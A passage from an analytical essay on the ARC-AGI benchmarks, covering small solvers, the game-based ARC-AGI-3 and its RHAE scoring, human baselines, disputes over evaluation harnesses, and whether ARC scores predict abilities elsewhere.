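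*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When a model had written a correct program but got another exercise wrong, the program and the other answer agreed only 21.1% of the time. A correct program will rarely agree with a wrong answer, so this figure was bound to be low. Each exercise also took place in a fresh session, so the model couldn't look back at its program and had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations.

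A sounder finding is that the models' success is unreliable. The team gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of exercises for each of 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five exercises. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20. ARC's ordinary scoring, which allows two attempts, can therefore credit a model with a skill it shows only some of the time. This adds to Chollet's own doubts about right-or-wrong marking.

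A model may also produce a correct grid by using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues studied this in *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (2026), which *PotARCin* cites. They asked models to state their rules for ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. When models received the grids as text, the best matched people's accuracy but relied on surface features more often than people did. When models received images, they produced far fewer correct grids, although many of their stated rules were the intended ones. ARC scores can therefore overestimate a model's understanding when the grids are given as text and underestimate it when they are given as images.

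### Solvers that learn from very little

Several small systems have solved ARC puzzles without web-scale training or millions of practice puzzles, which makes it harder to dismiss good scores as merely a product of training scale. CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, starts with random settings for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It searches for the shortest description of all the grids, including the missing one, and takes its answer from that description. With 76,000 parameters and about 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC's first version and 4% of those in the second.

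The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters and scores 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the second. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working values. It updates the working values several times, revises the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) points out that recurrent models like this one train only on ARC data.

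A more ordinary design can do about as well. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in 90 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It learnt from the training puzzles and from the demonstrations in the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

These systems weaken Chollet's 2019 claim that deep learning needs a dense sample of the situations it will face. They also support his more basic idea that a solver can work out some new rules with very little knowledge of the world. Their designers did give them some help, such as the symmetries of ARC grids built into CompressARC's network. Until recently, such systems also did badly on longer rules, scoring 4–8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained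 from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Training from scratch rules out starting from web text but not practice on synthetic puzzles, so this model may have relied on more training data than the others.

AlexNot, which Case and Danger built and describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that compress a puzzle's data, without using a neural network. It improves its programs by an evolutionary process, and hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search. It solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the third-placed entry of 2025, which scored 12.64% and cost thousands of times more. The comparison favours AlexNot,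 because the 2025 entry was tested on private puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. That may be right, but the improvement is small. NVARC's network alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single score 2.6 points higher could be partly luck.

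Of these solvers, AlexNot is closest to what Chollet had in mind in 2019. It searches for a new program for each puzzle and needs only a few examples, and anyone can read its priors in its code. It solves only about one puzzle in seven, while GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of them. AlexNot might still be the more efficient learner by Chollet's formula, but checking this would require estimating how much of each solution GPT-6.2 already contained before it was given the puzzle.

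## Games without instructions, and the dispute over what is being tested

On 25 March 2026 ARC Prize released a third version of its test, with simple video games in place of grid puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

ARC Prize believed that practice on artificial puzzles had weakened the first two versions as tests of adaptation. Static puzzles also leave out much of what people do in an unfamiliar situation. The writer of a grid puzzle chooses the demonstrations, provides all the evidence at once and shows what a finished answer looks like. In a game, the player has to act to get any evidence. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that the games should test: exploring, building a model that predicts what each action will do, working out what to aim for, and planning how to get there.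 Games can also be scored by how much feedback a solver needs before it succeeds, as Chollet wanted in 2019.

### A game about paint

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, this means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a square. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reflexes don't help.

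One of the public games, which ARC Prize calls cd82, has a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner, all without explanation. A player who tries the keys will find that one rotates the container, another dips or pours the paint, and the way the container faces determines which side gets painted. The player still has to guess that the pattern is a target to copy. The task is then to turn the container the right way before each dip.

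Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Two never got past the second level, but most of those who did went on to finish, which suggests that the hard part is figuring out how the game works. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0%. It discovered the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth but never combined them into a plan for copying the pattern, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

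### How ARC Prize designed the games

ARC Prize set up its own studio, whose designers made the 135 games by hand. The games rely on Core Knowledge, but the list of what that covers differs from the one Chollet gave in 2019. The new list adds gravity, momentum and bouncing, and omits number. The designers avoided letters, digits, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also gave each game a four-character code, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal.

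Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learnt so far. To make sure that luck was not enough to win a level, ARC Prize had a program play at random and set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. It allowed a higher rate on tutorials, such as the first level of a game called ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, so developers have far less official material to practise on. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report.

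### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores a player by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Write h for the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a for the number the AI system took. The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for such an inefficient solution. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero.

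Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two quantities:

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The first quantity prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. A system that completes four levels out of five, for example, can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%. The RHAE for the whole test is the average of the game scores.

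Completing an early level adds little to a game's score. In one run of ka59, a game with seven levels, Opus 4.7 completed only the first level, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. The level weights add up to 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28, so its score for the first level must have been about 0.0204 × 28 = 0.57. That implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, since (28/37)² ≈ 0.57. If Opus had matched that baseline, it would still have scored only 1/28, or 3.6%, for the game.

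The formula squares the ratio after capping it, so a level can contribute up to 1.15² ≈ 1.32, but ARC Prize's online documentation gives the maximum as 1.15. The difference matters only when a system makes up for a slow level with fast ones. For example, a system that completes a five-level game and reaches the cap on the first four levels could take about 1.7 times the human number of actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game under the formula. With a maximum of 1.15, it could take only about 1.2 times the human number.

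To save money, ARC Prize also stops a run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level in an official run is therefore (1/5)² = 4%.

RHAE is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the right-or-wrong marking of the grid puzzles is. Each action brings new information about the game, so the number of actions is a rough measure of the experience a system needed. But RHAE doesn't account for priors, and a system can think for any length of time and use any tools it has between actions.

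### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had no instructions and one attempt at each game they played, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the median person as the baseline. If there are two people in the middle, it uses the one who took more actions. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize changed this in April because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that nobody else could reach by skill. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115% of human efficiency, so that one poor level would do less damage to an otherwise excellent game.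 The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize announced at launch that humans score 100%, but its figures for the public games show that people completed only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Many readers probably took the 100% as an average. OpenAI used the official records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35, so the baseline for bp35's last level is the slower of those two people's results.

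In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the baseline includes only people who succeeded and the scoring penalises anything less efficient. The accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize published its method and no choice of baseline would have made the first models look good. But the criticism of the headline is fair, because a score of 100% represents a typical successful player on every level of every game, and few individual testers would reach it. A machine that scored 50% on the public games would be doing about as well as the average tester.

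### From under 1% to 100%

A model plays these games through software called a harness, which shows it each frame, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

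| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the four models that ARC Prize listed at launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The September figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for GPT-6.2 come from Faisal.

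Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months, still a very large improvement.

Other companies soon caught up. In November ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in its results table, but it lists the Provider Adapter scores for OpenAI's models, so these two scores may also come from the Provider Adapter. Some models that do well on the grid puzzles still do badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

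### How early models failed and how Astra played

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. It used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand and identified three main kinds of error.

The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out its purpose, as Opus did with the paint. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a key-combining game, as the ball-and-bricks game Breakout, and wasted moves testing Breakout's rules. The models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus won the first level of ka59 while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus clicked on one target after another instead.

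Opus tended to settle too quickly on a false theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game with mirrored movement, for instance, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but kept generating guesses that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

By September, Astra was writing itself notes in an algebra-like shorthand. In a game with extendable parts, one of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

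When researchers also let Astra write and run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had no such check in ka59, where it carried a false theory from one level to the next.

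Astra also played efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learnt to win. It now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win.

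### OpenAI's complaint

On 29 July 2026, five weeks before ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6, OpenAI explained why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.

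The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the record could hold only about 40 frames, while some games last for hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. The model kept its reasoning, and the software summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a sixth as much text, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person.

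This also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's explanation of the earlier errors. A model that completes a level without learning the game may understand it poorly, or it may have understood more than it wrote in its notes and then lost the rest. The runs with the official harness can't distinguish between these explanations.

Users can choose how much Astra reasons before each reply, and ARC Prize tested every setting on the semi-private games.

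| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in that column may be chance. With the Standard harness, the model scored lowest at the low setting and twice as high with no reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

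The bottom row also suggests that the Provider Adapter does more than preserve hidden reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of that gain may come from how it handles a long history.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a common set-up

ARC Prize tests every model in the same plain harness, without extra tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official scores use a standard approach without company-specific settings. If each company chose its own set-up, a difference in score could come from the model or from the software around it.

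ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help to approach a new task. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a harness. As with refinement loops, it expects companies to build the most general ideas into their own models. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for instance, began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

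The technical report also describes an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers worked with. The harness made an enormous difference to one unfamiliar game, tr87, and none to another, bp35, which is also one of the hardest public games for people. As ARC Prize points out, the high score on tr87 does show that the model could read the grids and use the controls.

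A shared harness also treats models less equally than it appears to. If one model does most of its thinking in private and another writes its thoughts in the reply, a harness that keeps only replies discards much more of the first model's thinking. The comparison with people has a similar problem. ARC Prize gave its human testers the same prompt and information as the models, but a person remembers what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down.

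In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the memory features its company designed for it. This is a sensible compromise, as long as anyone who quotes a score says which harness produced it.

### Outside teams and the public games

Several outside teams had already achieved nearly perfect scores on the 25 public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Schema, one of the best-known harnesses. Schema has the model study a game much as a physicist studies nature. The model first identifies which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against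 everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves.

Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game scored below 80%, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, whereas human testers had one attempt. The team also reported the scores itself, as do most teams on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

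| Harness | How it works | Public score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Can have a second agent build and test a simulation of the game | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks each proposed rule against all past frames before using a move | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | Writes a program that simulates the game, then plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam | Divides the work among six agents with fixed roles | 38.1% | $18,000 |
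| Continual Harness | Rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills | 20.5% | $774 |
| OpenClaw | Gives an adapted agent memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

The three highest scores date from July, and DreamTeam's and OpenClaw's from May. The teams also used different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each design. But the three systems at the top, like Schema, all have a model state its theory of the game exactly enough to test it against past events. In ARC Prize's study of early runs, models often failed to do this on their own.

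### Competition entries on hidden games

ARC Prize's competitions test whether a harness works on games its builders have never seen, which high scores on public games can't show. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the situations it had reached and scored 6.71%. Both relied on trying a great many actions to find a winning combination.

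By June 2026 the leading entries in the main contest used language models. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs led with The Duck, which runs a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open Qwen model. The model writes Python to examine the board and choose its actions, and the software discards the oldest messages as it goes. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it was left to improvise.

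The second- and third-place entries, Reki and forge, both show pictures of the board to Google's open Gemma model and prompt it for the next action or few actions. They also keep a record of the model's conclusions so far. Forge's developer built extra components for comparing possible moves, but the best run had them all switched off. The developer also warned that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

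Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and Fields Model came second. Tufa's final entry may differ much from the June version. Its score shows that a specially prepared system can handle many hidden games, contrary to ARC Prize's early view that such preparation helps only with games the developers have seen.

### Does a harness belong to the system?

Chollet's developer-aware criterion, which requires a task to be new to both a system and its developers, offers a way to settle each case. A general memory that a system uses for every job is part of the system, wherever the code runs. Any part of a harness that the developers wrote or chose because of what they knew about the test is their contribution. The same harness may contain both kinds of software.

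To show that public scores prove nothing, ARC Prize built and released a harness that replays moves recorded from human players. This is the most extreme example, because the score comes entirely from the developers' knowledge. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after it received manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the same games. No human wrote down the rules, but Gemini had them before it began, so its score is weak evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar game.

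Schema is harder to classify. The model had to discover each game's rules itself, but Schema's developers designed the procedure for discovering them with this test in mind, and could study all 25 games while they improved it. By Chollet's criterion, we should credit the model with finding the rules and the developers with much of the method. A run on the semi-private games would show whether the method works on rules the developers haven't seen, though they would still have prepared for the format.

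The system in Karten's *Continual Harness* avoids part of this problem because it was first used to play Pokémon, where it started without hand-made tools or knowledge specific to the games. It scored 20.5% on the public ARC games, much lower than Schema, but less of its score is likely to come from preparation for the test.

General-purpose software can still include ideas from people who knew the test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score from a kit that customers use to build all kinds of agents. But the harness that the team added for the games borrows a way of storing and searching past moves from PRO-LONG, whose developers were among ARC Prize's early partners in testing ARC-AGI-3. We therefore can't assume that the harness is as general as the kit.

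OpenAI's two settings have the strongest case for being counted as part of the system, because the company already used them in ChatGPT and Codex and they contain no information about the games. Its staff switched them on after studying failed runs, but this restored the conditions in which they train and sell the model. On this reasoning, the Provider Adapter score is the better measure of what Astra can do, and the Standard score shows how well it does when it must rely on its own notes.

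The criterion also applies to the model's weights, which neither harness can check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private test that also uses interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5, within the margin of error. We would expect this if Anthropic had targeted ARC's format, but the two tests may require different abilities.

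The same doubt applies to Astra. By July OpenAI's staff had studied the public games closely, so the type of game was no longer new to the company, even if every hidden game was. When a harness contains hand-written strategies, others can inspect its code. But if a company trains its model on thousands of similar games, the preparation is hidden in the weights, and the model can then take the official test in the plainest harness available.

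## Whether success on unfamiliar puzzles predicts success elsewhere

Even if no company had trained its models on similar games, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would only show that a model can learn small games played on a coloured grid. Chollet wants to know how well a system learns anything unfamiliar, which is a much broader ability. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, which they judge partly by their construct validity and predictive validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, such as fluid intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast how people do at something else, such as a job.

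A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because both increase with age, but it does not measure reading ability. Chollet's requirements for a test include evidence that scores predict success at real tasks, and in 2019 he had none for ARC.

### Correlations with other tests

A study in chemistry provides some evidence for the first two versions. As a molecule's bonds rotate, it takes on different shapes, some more stable than others. Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 language models the coordinates of the atoms in 30 shapes of the same molecule and asked them to rank the shapes by stability. They repeated this for 27 molecules, without naming them, and scored each ranking by

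τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of shapes in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. A random ranking scores about 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, which means that it put roughly five pairs in six in the right order.

The researchers then compared the models' scores with other facts about them. The table shows R², the share of variation in one measure that can be explained by a straight-line relation with the other. The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from 15 models.

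| Compared with | R² |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.83 |
| Total cost of running the model | 0.82 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.70 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.65 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 0.55 |
| Number of parameters | 0.23 |

ARC-AGI-2 had the strongest correlation of all the benchmarks, ahead of two tests with scientific content. But with so few models, its lead may be partly luck, and the cost of running a model correlated almost as strongly. Semakin and colleagues think the correlations most likely reflect general progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

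Release date may therefore play the same role as age does in the example of shoe size. Write x for the ARC-AGI-2 score, y for the molecule score and z for the release date. The correlation between x and y is √0.83, or about 0.911. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a correlation of 0.93 with release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for release date is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)) = (0.911 − 0.865) / (1 − 0.865) ≈ 0.34.

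ARC-AGI-2 would then account for about 12% of the remaining variation, instead of 83%. If the correlations with release date were 0.95, it would account for less than 1%.

High correlations between benchmarks are normal. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for different types. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises these figures.

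Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for correlations of this kind, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. It describes how strongly abilities go together, not how many abilities a person has. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive across 39 language models. However, researchers disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* cites analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and the limited variety of the benchmarks. If most benchmarks mainly measure one general ability, ARC scores will predict other scores fairly well, but so will scores from nearly any other benchmark.

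The molecule study also measured skill rather than learning, because the models got no feedback and had no chance to improve. Comparing ARC scores with a measure of how quickly models learn would suit Chollet's purposes better. Singh and colleagues' board game experiment allows a small comparison of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly more per dollar than Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times as high. Two models are far too few to establish anything, and the result depends on what each company charges. Neither study shows how well ARC scores predict performance in an actual job.

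### From one version of ARC to the next

In May 2025, a system's score on one version of ARC did not even predict its score on the next. Chollet and colleagues listed seven systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on the first version, and all seven scored between 0.9% and 3% on the second. They regard scores below 5% as little more than noise, so the second version could not yet distinguish between these systems.

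The same thing happened a year later, when GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2 but badly on ARC-AGI-3. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed results up to February 2026 and found that every type of system scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They concluded that all of them had a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That conclusion has not lasted, since GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of both versions.

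These drops do not show that any version is invalid, because ARC Prize intends ARC-AGI-3 to test abilities that the grid puzzles leave out, such as exploration. But the drops create a practical problem, because a test can predict differences between models only while their scores differ. On each version of ARC, nearly every system has scored close to zero at first, and the leading systems have come close to 100% within a few years or even months. Researchers can check what a version's scores predict only between those two points.

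ARC Prize (2025) also claims that the test "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024, a claim about the field as a whole that doesn't depend on ranking individual models. o3 did score far above earlier models, and reasoning systems did turn out to be important. But this is a single success, and ARC Prize identified it after the event.

Chollet made a similar claim about ARC-AGI-3 in advance. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said after the launch that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly in September with GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports that ARC Prize has since pointed to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize believes these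 achievements draw on the same abilities as its games: finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration. The timing is consistent with this view, but an earlier proof makes the connection less clear.

### A model that proved a conjecture but failed the games

On 10 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public and announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. A cycle is a loop that follows the lines back to where it started. In the 1970s several mathematicians guessed that every graph has a collection of cycles that covers each line exactly twice, unless a single line is the only link between two parts of the graph. A loop that crossed such a line could not get back. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are cycles that together cover each edge twice.

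The same model had scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary people can learn in a few minutes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by a commentator who likes the test, called the score "scandalous". This combination would be surprising in a person, and it has at least three possible explanations.

OpenAI blames the test set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. On the public games, OpenAI changed two settings and closed 25 points of the 35-point gap between the model's score and its estimate of the average tester's score. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they were available to all customers and not made for ARC.

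The conditions for the proof were also much more generous. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that OpenAI's prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up. We are therefore comparing a large group of agents with hours to work to a single agent that kept losing track of its reasoning.

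OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol had done well at other games, including Pokémon FireRed, but this is weaker evidence. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, had already objected to such examples in a 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarises. He argued that models are trained on so much text about Pokémon that nobody can separate learning from recall. A better example is a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Even there, the training data could have included text about the original game, and the cards' effects are written on them.

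The set-up can't be the whole explanation. With its memory restored, the model still scored about ten points below the average tester, who could not have proved the conjecture. Perhaps the two tasks require different abilities. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture knows exactly what to prove, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. Bedi's experiment with the public games fits this, because Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost perfectly once it had manuals for them.

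People and models have different strengths. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four separate scales of ability because no single scale could fit both. It argues that most people do very well on ARC but hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The contrast is real, although the paper exaggerates how well people do on ARC. LeGris and colleagues' online workers solved only 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC's first version.

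The remaining explanation is that mathematics suits the way developers train models. Chollet and his colleagues hold that AI can automate a field if the training data cover the necessary knowledge and answers can be checked reliably. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) also highlights this condition in its summary of their analysis. Mathematics has a huge literature and proofs that others can check. Howlett reports that the proof was short, needed surprisingly few new ideas, and mostly combined methods already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems, because experts may stop working on a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty.

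Only the first of the two conditions clearly separates mathematics from the games. The model could check its answers in the games too, because a game shows when a level is complete. But for the games it lacked years of written work on the same type of problem.

OpenAI's explanation has the strongest evidence, because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the effect. The other two explanations are harder to separate, since the unfamiliar task was also the one without a stated goal. Researchers could separate them by giving models clearly stated, checkable problems in a field with almost no literature. If the models did well, the lack of a stated goal would be the better explanation for their trouble with the games. Whichever explanation is right, the official July score was a poor predictor of what the model could do in mathematics, and ARC Prize's claim that proofs and games draw on the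 same abilities needs more support than two later successes.

### Is ARC too narrow?

Critics of the grid puzzles asked early on whether they could support any conclusion about general intelligence. After o3's success, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's score was evidence of intelligence or of ARC's limited use in measuring it. The puzzles all involve small coloured grids and a fixed rule, and the answer is always another grid. A system could become very good at finding such rules without becoming any better at learning a language or running a shop.

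A model may also draw a correct grid without understanding the rule. The models in *PotARCin* often drew the right grid but failed one or more of the further exercises on the same puzzle.

ARC Prize largely concedes that even the games in ARC-AGI-3 are narrow, describing the benchmark as having a "tightly bounded scope and format". Every game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize accepts that the real world is far more complex and open-ended.

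A narrow test can still be useful. Doctors learn something about general health from a patient's resting heart rate, but only because they have compared heart rates with later illness in large numbers of people. Without similar evidence for ARC, its narrowness is a serious objection to drawing general conclusions from a high score. Narrowness matters less for a low score, provided the test is set up fairly, because failure to learn even one simple game shows that a system can't learn everything.

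### Choosing tasks that machines fail

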